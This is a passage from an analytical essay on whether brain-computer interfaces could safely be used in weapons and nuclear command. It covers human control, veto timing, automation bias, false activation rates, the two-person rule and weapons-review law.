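The loss *S* depends on whether the government can respond before the enemy's warheads arrive. In an example with invented numbers, starting the war brings a loss of 60, and suffering a first strike brings a loss of 70 if the government responds in time and 100 if it responds too late. A government that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of responding in time puts *S* at 76, and would strike first if it thought an enemy attack was more than 79 per cent likely. If it came to believe that the enemy had become much faster, it might lower its estimate of responding in time to 20 per cent. *S* would then rise to 94, and the government would strike first if it thought an attack was more than 64 per cent likely.

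The enemy's intentions have not changed in this example, and its real speed need not have changed either, because the belief alone makes its rival readier to strike. If the enemy notices this, it has reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of an attack, which makes it readier to strike too.

A neural command system could create this danger even if it didn't work, because a government might exaggerate its BCIs' abilities or a rival might believe a company's claims about reaction times. But a well-informed rival would know that saving a few seconds in a launch process lasting minutes could not change its chance of responding from 80 to 20 per cent. The fear would be more reasonable if the rival thought the enemy had also removed consultations and checks. There appears to be no public evidence that any government believes this about neural command. Secrecy might make the fear harder to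 correct, since a rival would have to guess which steps remained.

### Forces that can wait

The main reply to Schelling's problem is that a country can deter an attack if its weapons will survive one. Durkalec and colleagues report that all nuclear powers recognise the importance of being able to retaliate after an enemy strikes first, although they interpret the requirement differently. In the invented example, suppose that most of the government's forces could survive, so that responding late meant a loss of 72 instead of 100. If the government then came to believe that the enemy had become faster, the point at which it struck first would fall only from 85 to 84 per cent. Survivable enemy forces would also help, because the government would lose more by starting a war.

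Chambers and colleagues also value the option of a quick launch, because an enemy gains little by attacking empty silos. A faster command system could therefore strengthen deterrence if the enemy believed it would send a launch order only after a real attack. But the enemy could also see the system as preparation for a surprise attack, since it could send a first-strike order as quickly as a retaliation order. If leaders used the system to decide on less evidence, it would also raise the danger from false alarms.

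Survivable weapons remove most of this trade-off. A president whose submarines could still retaliate the next day loses much less by waiting for the radar report. The Deccan Herald notes that the idea of a strict deadline for responding dates from before the United States had an arsenal more likely to survive a first strike. Missiles in silos still create a deadline, but when a president also has forces that can survive an attack, the pressure to decide within minutes comes partly from plans and procedures, which governments can change.

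Neural control of conventional weapons could have a more indirect effect. Durkalec and colleagues think a nuclear war would most probably grow out of a regional conventional one. They list five decisions that leaders might face along the way, possibly in close succession:

- whether to send or answer nuclear signals
- whether to use a nuclear weapon in a limited way
- how to respond to an enemy's limited use
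- whether to expand limited attacks
- whether to escalate to all-out nuclear war

If BCIs and autonomous systems made conventional fighting much faster, leaders could have less time to understand what had happened on the battlefield before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. BCIs would probably contribute less to this than autonomous weapons, which don't have to wait for a person. Leaders might still slow down before using a nuclear weapon, if the fighting paused long enough for them to find out what their own machines had done.

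## Whether the person still decides

A person using a BCI still makes the decision as long as the system waits for a deliberate choice and leaves time to cancel it. A weapon that fires on an automatic brain response meets neither condition. Nuclear decisions are slow enough to allow for confirmation, so the larger danger there is that people accept a machine's advice without checking it, or feel they made a choice that the machine made.

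### Koecke's two armed vehicles

Meaningful human control requires that a person understand a use of force and have the power to intervene in it. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and nobody has settled how much understanding or power is enough. Hepworth and colleagues report that a UN expert group on these weapons has moved away from the phrase and now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

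Koecke applies the idea to the two hypothetical armed vehicles described earlier. Mode A, the active version, fires when the soldier imagines pressing a button. Mode B, the reactive version, fires when the soldier's brain responds automatically to a target in a rapid series of images. Koecke finds Mode A no harder to control than an ordinary remote weapon, because the soldier can hesitate and look again before firing.

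Koecke tests Mode B against three requirements from a comparative study by Kwik. First, the soldier must understand the mission and the system, including which brain responses fire the gun and when they tend to be wrong. Simulator training could teach this. Second, the soldier must be able to choose whether to use the system in a given situation, which Mode B allows. Third, the soldier must stay in control during the attack, which includes being able to call it off. Mode B fails this requirement because, in Koecke's account, the response that fires the gun is the earliest sign that the soldier has noticed anything, which leaves no time for a veto. Switching the system off would prevent only later shots.

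Koecke borrows Noel Sharkey's example of a man without a uniform who fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. In Mode A the soldier could wait to see what the man did next, whereas in Mode B the man could be killed just because the soldier saw the rifle.

A 2017 experiment gives some idea of how often such mistakes might happen. Participants watching rapid images had to respond to people with guns and spare people without them. The median error rate was between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. Koecke gives no error rate for people who had time to think, so it is unclear how many of the errors the speed caused.

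Koecke argues that testing soldiers beforehand would not be enough to justify Mode B. Soldiers could respond to simulated scenes, then review the same scenes without time pressure, and an army could approve those whose quick responses nearly always matched their considered ones. But the legal duty to spare civilians, she says, continues throughout an operation. She also argues that Mode B could at best equal the same soldier deciding consciously, so armies would always have a safer option.

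That claim may be too strong. *Brave New World*, an earlier legal analysis by Stephen White (2008), cites research on people with damage to the brain's visual area who could locate objects they were not aware of seeing. They were often more accurate than healthy people who could barely see what they were judging. Unconscious processing may therefore locate an object more accurately than a conscious guess, but it is much less likely to work out why a man is holding a rifle.

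The military case for Mode B is that if combat gets faster, the law should give more weight to military need so that people can keep pace. Koecke replies that a ban on Mode B would bind both sides, so neither would be at a disadvantage. Koecke also argues that the pace of combat depends on the weapons armies choose, so an army that speeds up the fighting with Mode B cannot then use that speed to justify it.

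Neither reply helps an army whose enemy ignores the ban or uses faster autonomous weapons, but Mode B might not help it much either. Koecke and White both assume that the brain can spot a target faster than a computer can. This was more plausible in 2008. Software can now search dozens of video frames a second, while the brain response takes 250 to 500 milliseconds to appear, so an army that wanted speed above all else would leave the soldier out.

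### Whether the response comes before awareness

Koecke's description of Mode B relies on the claim that the brain responds before the soldier is aware of the target. White makes the same claim and cites a DARPA-funded study of rapid image viewing, in which brain activity revealed a target before the participant could press a button. But pressing a button takes time, so participants may have been aware of the target well before they pressed.

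These systems often rely on the P300. Many researchers once took its later part, the P3b, for a sign of awareness itself. According to *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, researchers have gradually come to link the P3b to what the brain does with something it has already perceived, such as sorting it into a category or preparing to report it.

Separating perceiving from reporting is hard because people usually have to say what they saw. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* describes one solution, which is to show people things they can easily see but that don't matter for their task. In work by Pitts and colleagues, relevant stimuli produced a strong P3b, while irrelevant ones that people also reported seeing produced none. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* points out a weakness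 in this result. Participants said whether they had seen the irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials, so they relied on memories that were on average more than five minutes old.

Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested whether the P3b is missing when people don't have to report a stimulus because they also see it less clearly. Their participants did have a poorer experience of the stimuli when they had nothing to report, but this did not affect the size of the P3b.

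If the P3b follows perception, the soldier in Mode B has probably already seen the target when the gun fires. Koecke would then be wrong to call the response subconscious, but her objection would still hold, because seeing a man with a rifle is different from deciding to shoot him. The P3b seems to mark whatever matters for the task, so it might also appear when the soldier thinks "that could be one" or "that one is a civilian". A moment of awareness also helps little if the soldier has no time to act on it.

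### Stopping an action already under way

The best-known experiments on this question are by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, and White describes them in detail. In 1983 Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they wanted while watching a dot of light move quickly around a circle. They noted the dot's position when they first became aware of the intention to move. Brain activity began nearly 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people became aware of the intention only about 200 milliseconds before it, so the brain had apparently started preparing about 350 milliseconds before the person decided.

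Some people took this as evidence against free will. Libet drew the narrower conclusion that a person can still cancel the act in the last fraction of a second, an ability others have called "free won't".

Libet's method depends on how accurately people can time their own intentions. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) used a similar clock with a paralysed man. An implant read his intention to move his hand, and a sleeve then stimulated his muscles to move it. When he had intended the movement, he typically judged that it happened about half a second earlier than it did. He was one person with an unusual way of moving, but his error was larger than the 350-millisecond gap that Libet reported.

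A 2016 study tested the veto without relying on a clock. Blankertz and colleagues describe it as a "duel" between a person and a computer. Each of the ten participants had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point by pressing the button while the light was green and lost one by pressing it after the light turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a decoder to recognise the readiness potential, the slow build-up of activity before a movement. The computer then turned the light red whenever the decoder predicted a press.

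Participants beat the computer in about two-thirds of the random trials but only a third of those with predictions. When the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active, they could nearly always stay still, even though the readiness potential had begun up to a second earlier. If it changed later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button.

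Early brain activity therefore doesn't commit a person to an action, but there is a deadline for cancelling the action. *Probing for Intentions* notes that another experiment put the deadline at about 130 milliseconds before the action, and Blankertz and colleagues expect it to vary from one movement to the next. People can sometimes stop even after the deadline. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports that people could hold back a movement they had partly begun, as long as the change in force had not passed a certain threshold.

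A machine that acted on the readiness potential would remove both chances. Blankertz and colleagues warn against triggering any critical action this way, because it saves time by removing the chance to reconsider. Their warning carries some weight because members of the same group developed the system that detects emergency braking early.

The warning also applies to Mode A. Koecke assumes that the soldier consciously decides before the gun fires. If designers set the decoder to act on the first signs of preparation, the soldier could lose the veto that makes Mode A acceptable. Koecke admits that her division of BCIs into active and reactive is somewhat simplified. How long the decoder waits matters more for human control than which type of BCI it is. Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, argues that such interfaces need to include people's ability to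 cancel pending actions. A decoder would then have to detect a change of mind as well as an intention.

### The gap between thought and act

A soldier holding a rifle can think about firing without doing it. White's main argument is that a BCI weapon could erase the distinction between thinking about firing and firing. The weapon might fire when the pilot's brain recognised an object or began to prepare a movement. It could be impossible to establish afterwards that the pilot had chosen to shoot, which is a problem for criminal law.

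Firing at the moment of recognition would be most dangerous in the cases that need the most thought. The brain usually recognises a face in about 170 milliseconds but takes longer if the face is ambiguous. White points out that a pilot would probably need this extra time to tell a combatant from someone the law protects.

White also cites a study in which a computer predicted people's actions from their brain activity with 71 per cent accuracy. A weapon that fired on such predictions would often fire in error, and even when a prediction matched the person's intention, the weapon could carry out an act the person would have cancelled.

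Koecke thinks Mode A avoids these problems, but its command is itself a thought. A soldier considering whether to fire may well imagine firing. With a real button this is harmless, because the soldier's finger does not move. An imagined press is equivalent to a real one only if the decoder can distinguish a decision from a rehearsal. Designers could choose a mental command unrelated to shooting, such as imagining a movement of the left foot, though soldiers might come to associate that with firing too.

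### What a confirmation step would cost

The obvious way to fix Mode B is to let the soldier confirm or cancel each shot. The table compares some designs using invented times, with the decoder detecting the brain's response 0.4 seconds after an image appears and the soldier needing 0.7 seconds to recognise a target, decide and press a button. For comparison, drivers in the Berlin braking study took 0.66 seconds to react.

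| Design | Time from image to shot |
|---|---|
| Mode B, firing at once | 0.4 seconds |
| Ordinary button without a BCI | 0.7 seconds |
| Mode B, firing after half a second unless the soldier cancels | 0.9 seconds |
| Mode B, firing after the soldier checks the flagged image and presses a button | 1.1 seconds |

Both repairs make Mode B slower than an ordinary button. A pause of less than 0.3 seconds would keep some of the advantage, but the soldier would barely have time to stop a movement, let alone reconsider. If a new image appeared every 0.2 seconds, the soldier would also see at least two more during a half-second pause, and might not know which one the gun was about to act on.

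Gregor Noll's *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014) argues that these weapons could comply with the law only if a person reviewed every targeting decision, which would use up the time the weapons were meant to save.

Confirmation works better in image searches, where an analyst can check the few flagged images and still save time. People then decide whether to attack as they normally would, after someone has looked properly. Afina says users must have an "unconditional" ability to override the machine. They could have that with a missile-warning system that leaves minutes to spare, but not with a gun that fires within half a second.

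### Noll on language and judgement

Noll also argues that Mode B would skip the kind of thinking the law requires. He uses the term "neuroweapons" only for systems that bypass consciousness, so his argument does not cover Mode A.

The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To apply this rule, someone has to imagine what the attack might do and compare harm with advantage, which have no common unit. Noll thinks this judgement depends on language, and notes that armed forces arrange for commanders to discuss such questions with legal advisers. A fast brain response might be enough to pick out a man with a gun, but it could not be enough to judge whether attacking him was worth the danger to a family next door.

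To test this view, Noll imagines a machine that seems to solve the problem. Engineers record the brain activity, eye movements and spoken judgements of legal experts working through simulated attacks, then use the recordings to write software that makes the same decisions. The experts correct its mistakes, and unusual cases go to a commander with a legal adviser. Noll says someone who believes thought is nothing but brain activity would find nothing missing. He thinks the machine would lack the discussion in which experts put their reasons into words and test them on each other.

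Koecke replies that soldiers in the heat of combat don't reason this way either. The rule on civilian harm leaves a broad margin of judgement and relies largely on common sense and good faith, so a soldier might be able to make a sound estimate subconsciously. In her view, Mode B is unlawful because the soldier cannot guide, predict or veto the result.

This is a good answer for a soldier who has only seconds. But Koecke's view is closer to Noll's than it first appears, because she values the veto partly as a chance to step back and respond to reasons. Noll's account also fits group decisions better than firefights. A nuclear conference consists mostly of talk, and anyone on the call can, in principle, ask for the reasons behind a recommendation, which nobody could do with a brain signal.

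Noll also discusses research on pooling several people's brain signals. A weapon that fired on a pooled signal might be more accurate than one linked to a single soldier, but nobody in the group would have decided to fire.

### Advice that nobody checks

A person can press a physical button, with plenty of time, and still leave the decision to a machine. This danger, called automation bias, can arise even when the machine gives no explicit advice. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an AI system that influences commanders' decisions just by combining data from many sensors into a single picture.

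Little direct evidence shows how strong automation bias would be in a nuclear crisis, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether people trust advice more when it comes through a BCI. The false alarms caught during the Cold War are only mildly reassuring, because the American officers could compare several sources and Stanislav Petrov already distrusted his system, which was new. Officers might question a warning system much less after it had been right for years. An AI that merged all the sensor data into one verdict could also hide the kind of disagreement between sources that exposed the earlier false alarms.

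Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality experiment doesn't measure automation bias either. That would require giving participants mistaken advice and seeing whether they noticed.

A simple example shows why human approval is not enough. Suppose an AI system gives a wrong recommendation once in every 20, and officers must approve any action. If they catch eight out of ten errors, they act on bad advice 1 per cent of the time. If they come to trust the system and catch only three out of ten, the figure rises to 3.5 per cent.

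Researchers could test whether a BCI makes this worse by giving officers the same advice, some of it wrong, on a screen and through the device. No BCI can send detailed advice to the brain, so for now they would need a simpler test. They could use stimulation to calm some of the officers, as in the closed-loop devices Kamienski describes, and check whether those officers caught fewer errors than the others.

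### Feeling in control

People who move a hand can normally feel it move. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) points out that BCI users often lack this feedback. They have to judge whether they caused an action partly from what they see, which can mislead them.

*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies in which 15 people moved a cursor left or right by imagining that they were clasping a hand. The researchers delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds and, in one study, also reversed its direction in half the trials. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control. Interference usually weakened this feeling. But when someone was controlling the cursor badly and the interference corrected it, they could feel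 strongly in control, and a larger correction could strengthen the feeling. All the participants had first shown that they could use the BCI reasonably well, so lack of skill does not explain the result.

*Mine Works Better* summarises other experiments in which researchers faked some or all of the feedback. Some participants felt they were causing actions they had no control over. In one experiment, people operating a robotic body rated their sense of control at 3.1 out of 7 when 80 per cent of their attempts succeeded. The rating rose to 4.6 when fake successes brought the rate to 90 per cent.

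The errors have limits. Bertoni and colleagues could make their participant's hand, and a virtual hand he saw in its place, either follow the decoder or do the opposite of what it had read. He consistently said he had caused the movement when both hands followed the decoder, and that he had not when both did the opposite. When only one hand followed it, his answers varied, depending partly on the timing of a brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement.

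If a false activation fires a gun at a plausible target, the operator may sincerely believe they chose to fire, because they would have wanted that result. Software that quietly corrects poor commands could strengthen this belief while taking over more of the work. The experiments involved cursors and artificial bodies, and an operator might think much harder about a shot that killed someone. But if the operator's memory is unreliable, investigators will also need a record of what the decoder detected and when.

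The experiments offer some indirect support for Favaro and Schwarz's worry that an officer could mistake a machine's recommendation for their own judgement. The support is indirect because people in the experiments misjudged who moved a cursor, not where a belief came from.

### The president, the adviser and the launch officer

A president has minutes to choose a nuclear response, so the argument that there is no time for a conscious decision does not apply. A ten-second spoken confirmation would use about 2 per cent of the seven minutes for consultation in Blair's timetable. If an active BCI required this confirmation, the president would keep control of it, but mainly through the spoken words.

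A reactive BCI would be useless for choosing a strike option. If a list of options appeared on a screen, the president's brain might respond most strongly to one that was unexpected or that an adviser had just mentioned, even if the president did not want to order it. The briefing is the greater threat to the president's control, because a mistaken warning or a poor set of options could shape the decision before the president said anything.

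A passive BCI could be used to take the decision away from the person. White suggests in a footnote that if a BCI showed that a pilot was highly stressed, letting a computer make the final targeting decision might reduce indiscriminate attacks. Nobody appears to have proposed this for a president. Fear would be a reasonable response to news of a nuclear attack, so a high stress reading would not show that the president was unfit to decide.

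An adviser doesn't order a launch but is supposed to give the president an independent judgement. If the head of Strategic Command and the defence secretary both repeat the same AI system's recommendation, the president in effect hears one opinion twice. An adviser's equivalent of a veto is rejecting the machine's advice, which requires knowing that it came from a machine. This is obvious when the advice appears on a screen, but might not be if a device wrote it directly to the brain. No such device exists, so automation bias is the more immediate problem. Advisers could reduce it by stating their own view and reasons before seeing the machine's.

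A launch officer has the least to decide, because crews check only that an order is authentic, and other crews can usually launch if one officer refuses. Still, an officer has to turn a key deliberately and can refuse until the last moment. A reactive BCI that launched when an officer's brain recognised a matching code would remove the chance to refuse after checking the order. Requiring the same response from a second officer would not restore that chance, because both might react to the code before either could object. An active BCI that detected an imagined key turn would give the officer more chance to decide. But an officer who mentally rehearsed the procedure during a 24-hour shift might produce the same signal as one carrying out an order.

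## Whether a decoded order could be trusted

No published BCI is nearly reliable enough for nuclear command. Codes, two-person rules and separate crews would stop many stray signals from a headset. These safeguards would be less effective if every headset ran the same software, or if the device automatically attached the codes to an order.

### The always/never requirement

Under the always/never requirement, nuclear weapons must work when the president orders their use and at no other time. The "never" half covers accidents, equipment failures, human mistakes and malice, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a description of a documentary on the subject. The two halves conflict, and each nuclear-armed state has balanced them slightly differently (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes a "usability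 paradox" in which an enemy must believe the weapons are ready for rapid use, but one person or a mechanical fault must not be able to set them off.

American designers set numerical limits for part of the "never" requirement. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, keeps both limits. They apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it. They do not cover a misread brain signal, because if the mistaken order reached the weapon in the correct form, the weapon would explode as designed.

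The military also measures the "always" half. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that requires estimates of how likely crews are to receive a valid order and carry out every step. For the radio link between airborne command posts and the silos, 99 per cent connectivity counts as fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent as unacceptable. The results are classified. These measures assume the order is valid, so a command system could score well on them and still be prone to sending orders nobody had given.

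### Codes and accidental signals

When a launch crew receives an encrypted order, the two officers open a safe with two padlocks and compare the order with a code inside. Euronews' *In case of nuclear war, Air Force has 247 women at the ready* (2018) reports that each officer knows the combination to only one padlock. The crew must also enable the missile before it can launch. Wiese quotes an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol.

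The warhead has its own lock, a switch that opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. The pattern shows that a person intends to use the weapon, and a person has to enter it because the weapon cannot store it. Any other pattern makes the switch lock up. Engineers choose patterns that lightning and static electricity are extremely unlikely to produce.

An active BCI has the opposite problem, because it detects signals that the brain also produces when nobody is giving an order. Designers could make an accidental match less likely by requiring a sequence, such as 20 imagined movements of the left or right hand in a set order. If stray signals were random, they would match the sequence about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). But the officer would also struggle to enter it. In the robot-swarm experiment by Canal and colleagues, the decoder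 misread 21.8 per cent of such choices. At that rate, an officer would enter all 20 correctly in only 0.7 per cent of attempts. Even with 98 per cent accuracy per choice, about one attempt in three would fail.

If the system accepted codes with up to four errors, the officer with the 21.8 per cent error rate would succeed 55 per cent of the time, but one random sequence in 169 would also pass. A better decoder would ease this trade-off. A keypad nearly avoids it, because people rarely mistype a code and can see when they have.

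The simplest safeguard would be to keep the codes out of the BCI. If the officer still had to type or read out a code, a false activation alone could not produce a valid order, but the BCI would save little or none of the time that authentication takes. A device that attached stored codes automatically would be far more dangerous, and the danger would be greatest if the president used it. If the device misread the president's choice and then attached the right codes, the launch crews would have no reason to reject the order.

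### Identity and coercion

Differences between people's brain signals might help identify the person giving an order, but each person's signals also change from day to day and under stress. A strict identity check might therefore reject the president in a crisis, while a looser one would be easier for an impostor to pass. And if someone copied the president's brain signals, officials could not replace them the way they can replace a stolen code.

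A brain-based identity check would not show that the president was acting freely, since a president giving an order at gunpoint would also pass it. A passive BCI that detected fear would not prove coercion, since a nuclear attack would frighten anyone.

Suppose a detector flagged 90 per cent of coerced orders and 20 per cent of genuine ones given under extreme stress. If one order in 1,000 were coerced, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. A system that blocked every flagged order would also stop a fifth of the genuine ones, a serious failure of the "always" requirement. These rates are invented, but the problem would remain as long as coercion was rare and fear was common.

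Requiring other people's agreement protects against coercion better than checking brain signals for signs of it. An attacker who held one missile crew would still need a vote from another crew or an airborne command post to force a launch. A prearranged word meaning "I am being forced" would also be easier to interpret than a brain signal.

### What a second officer can see

The authority to use nuclear weapons is different from the physical ability to use them, as War on the Rocks explains. The president has the authority, but the two-person rule divides the ability among several people so none of them can act alone. Missile crews will still have two officers when the new Sentinel missile replaces the current one, according to Air Force Global Strike Command (2026).

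The second officer is there to catch mistakes as well as to turn a key. The U.S. Air Force rule requires each person to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect act promptly. With a BCI, a colleague would imagine a movement instead of reaching for a switch, so the second officer could not see the mistake being made. A screen could display each decoded command before it took effect, but only as the software had inferred it. The second officer would have to ask whether the colleague meant it, and asking would do more to prevent a mistake than the BCI would.

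A passive BCI could support the rule in a more limited way by alerting one officer when the other was falling asleep. It would not need any connection to the launch equipment.

### How often decoders misfire

For a launch officer, the most important figure is the number of false activations per hour while the officer intends to do nothing. No one appears to have published this figure for anything like a launch centre. Accuracy on deliberate choices can't replace it, because a missile officer might wear a headset for 24 hours without needing to send a launch command.

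The nearest figure from a military trial is the five false alarms an hour that DARPA reported for its image-search system in 2012. That is five million times as frequent as one in a million hours, but it is only a rough comparison because the system detected responses to pictures, not deliberate commands.

The recent evidence from home use is too limited to show whether a decoded order could be trusted. The 2026 study of a paralysed man with an implant covered more than 3,800 hours. Even if he had had no false activations, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about one in 1,270 hours. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million hours would take about three million hours without a false activation, which is 342 years of continuous use by one person or almost four years by 90 people.

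Movement, fatigue and day-to-day changes all make decoders less reliable. If a decoder stopped working, as it did for Canal and colleagues' user, a missile crew could not postpone its shift. Officers can calibrate a decoder during drills but not during a real nuclear attack, so it would have to work under stress for which it had no examples. Rehearsing the launch procedure could also trigger the decoder, and Wiese reports that crews study and do on-the-job training during quiet periods on alert.

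In their 2025 primer, Mantellassi and Madziwa say advanced neurotechnology is unreliable for three reasons: its components are limited, devices and signals degrade inside the body, and the brain is not fully understood. Better software could help with the first problem, but it could not supply recordings of officers in a real nuclear war.

### Ninety officers for a year

Suppose engineers achieved a rate of one false activation per million hours, and every American missile officer on duty wore the device. Pairs of officers staff 45 launch centres, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which makes 90 people. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *90 @ Nite* supports this figure, because its missile wing, one of three, has 30 officers on duty in 15 centres. Over a year, the total is

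90 × 24 × 365 = 788,400 officer-hours.

The expected number of false activations is 788,400 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.8 a year. The chance of at least one in a year is about 55 per cent.

The total would be lower if officers took the headsets off to sleep. The Department of Defense says crew members rest in turn, with at least one awake. If each slept eight hours a day, the waking total would be 525,600 hours and the expected number about 0.5. The count leaves out submarine crews, bomber crews and everyone in the warning and command centres.

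None of these false activations would launch a missile under the present rules, because it would not be enabled and a launch would still need the other officer and a vote from a second crew or an aircraft. The example shows how often the first barrier would fail.

Now suppose that both officers in a centre must send the command within one second of each other. If each has a false activation rate of λ per hour and their errors are independent, the errors coincide about 2λ²*t* times per hour, where *t* is one second expressed in hours. The 45 pairs spend a total of 394,200 hours a year on duty, so we would expect 0.0000000002 coincidences a year, or one every 4.6 billion years.

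That result holds only if the two officers' false activations are independent. Some might have a common cause, and the table shows what would happen if even a small share of them did.

| Check on a false activation | Expected number a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Two officers, errors independent | 0.0000000002 | 4.6 billion years |
| Two officers, 1% of errors shared | 0.004 | 250 years |
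| Two officers, 10% of errors shared | 0.04 | 25 years |

Shared software is the most obvious cause. If both headsets used the same decoder, a faulty update could make both misread the same harmless brain activity. Buying the headsets from different companies would help, but both officers would still hear the same alarm and look at the same display. If a sudden noise produced brain activity that resembled the launch command, two different decoders might both decode it as the command.

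A second crew elsewhere would be less likely to hear the same noise, but it might have received the same update. When its staff and contractors handle nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy requires that at least two independent safeguards be able to stop every credible accident. Safeguards that depend on each other count as one. By that standard, two officers with identical headsets might count as only one safeguard. The department also prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, which here would mean leaving the BCI out.

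Independent errors would not be enough of a safeguard if the decoders were much worse. If each officer's decoder produced one false activation per hour, false activations in the same pair would coincide about 219 times a year, even with independent errors.

The rate of false activations could also change overnight. Suppose a decoder makes one decision a second and the officer's resting signal varies along a bell curve. For only one false activation in a million hours, the threshold must be about 6.2 standard deviations above the resting average. If that average then drifted towards the threshold, the rate would rise very quickly.

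| Drift towards the threshold | Hours between false activations, per officer | Expected number a year, 90 officers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 0.8 |
| Half a standard deviation | 46,000 | 17 |
| One standard deviation | 2,800 | 280 |

A threshold that high would also block real commands. If imagining the movement raised the signal by three standard deviations, the decoder would detect it less than once in 1,000 tries. The officer could hold the thought longer while the software averaged out the random noise, and a nuclear decision leaves enough time for that. But averaging would not remove the drift, and stress during a real alarm might shift both officers' signals together.

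### Interference and interception

Researchers have shown that attackers can inject false signals into some BCIs and intercept the data that some transmit. According to Mantellassi and Madziwa, false or altered data could cause movements the user did not intend. They object to calling this "brain hacking" because the attacker breaks into a connected device by fairly traditional means and does not enter the brain. Patrissi's warning about nuclear command, in HSToday, is based partly on the same research, but nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a nuclear system.

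The calculations for independent errors do not apply to a deliberate attack. Someone who found a weakness in one headset could try to exploit it in every headset of the same model, and could choose when to attack.

Keyboards, radios and phones have weaknesses too. Malicious software can record or alter what someone types, an enemy can jam a radio, and a caller can impersonate an officer. But people can check these messages in ways that are hard to apply to a brain signal. A typed code either matches the expected one or does not. A radio message can carry a code that reveals whether it was altered. An officer on the phone can ask questions, as officers did in June 1980 when their screens disagreed.

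An order sent through a BCI could be wrong before it reaches any of these checks, because the signal at the electrodes may be false or the decoder may misread it. Interception could also reveal more than it would with a keyboard, which transmits the keys someone presses. If a BCI sends its raw recordings to another computer, they might also reveal that a crew was tired or alarmed.

The order would still travel by radio or cable, so a BCI would add its own weaknesses to theirs. It would also have to connect to old launch equipment that most modern computers cannot communicate with. One officer told Wiese that the codes staff call this "protection through antiquity". That protection may weaken even without BCIs, because Sentinel will link its silos and launch centres with modern fibre-optic cables. Engineers will have to secure the new network anyway, and leaving out neural headsets would give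 them one less device to protect.

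## What law and nuclear commitments now require

No treaty appears to forbid a BCI in nuclear command. The main international pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are political commitments, not legally binding ones. A state could formally comply with most of them even if its officers or advisers did little more than pass on a machine's conclusions. The law on conventional weapons is stricter. Many states must review a BCI weapon before using it, and a state is legally responsible for an unlawful strike even if nobody can prove what the operator intended.

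### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts one has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish the result.

The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules. Britain and France joined on the understanding that the protocol's new rules apply only to conventional weapons. The weapons review required by Article 36 therefore matters much more for a headset that controls drones than for one used in a nuclear launch centre.

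It is not always clear whether a BCI needs a review. *Cyborg Soldiers*, by Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) of the University of Essex, explains that "weapon" usually means a device that injures people or damages objects, while "means of warfare" is broader and includes equipment that makes an attack possible. A headset that steers an armed drone hurts nobody itself, but it would probably count as a means of warfare. *No More Humans?*, a research proposal from the Federmann Cyber Security Center in Jerusalem, notes that there is no consensus on how to define either term.

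Lubell and Al-Khateeb think a headset that only monitors a soldier's health would not need a review, but that it might need one if it also stimulated the brain to improve performance. A BCI that passed on threat alerts from an AI system might also need a review, because the alerts could influence a decision to attack. Reviewers would have to examine how accurate the alerts were and how they affected the soldier. Such a BCI could help to form the soldier's intention, whereas lawyers normally treat a weapon as a tool that follows a person's intention.

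Noll doubts that a review could work. He argues that if a weapon spreads the thinking across people and machines, nobody can assess whether its future use would be lawful. Reviewers could at least measure how often the weapon fired by mistake and how long the soldier had to cancel.

A more practical problem is that decoders keep changing after review. Reviewers might approve a headset after testing it on 50 soldiers, but each new wearer would train a new decoder and recalibrate it regularly. The review would be more useful if it set a maximum rate of false activations and required soldiers to check their decoders against that limit before each mission.

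### Who answers for an unlawful strike

In late 2026 the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, published a series on *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare*, a book by the retired air commodore William Boothby. One entry, "The Brain Firing", discusses whether controlling weapons through a BCI is lawful and who is liable for the results. It opens by saying that soldiers "may soon" direct weapons with their thoughts. Another entry, "Neuro Hacking", covers cyberattacks on BCIs.

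Suppose a soldier's headset fires a gun and kills a farmer. If the soldier meant to shoot someone he knew was a civilian, he committed a war crime, just as he would have with a rifle. If the decoder produced a false activation, he lacked the intent that criminal law normally requires. If an AI alert wrongly identified the farmer as a fighter and the soldier reacted at once, he meant to shoot but believed the target was lawful.

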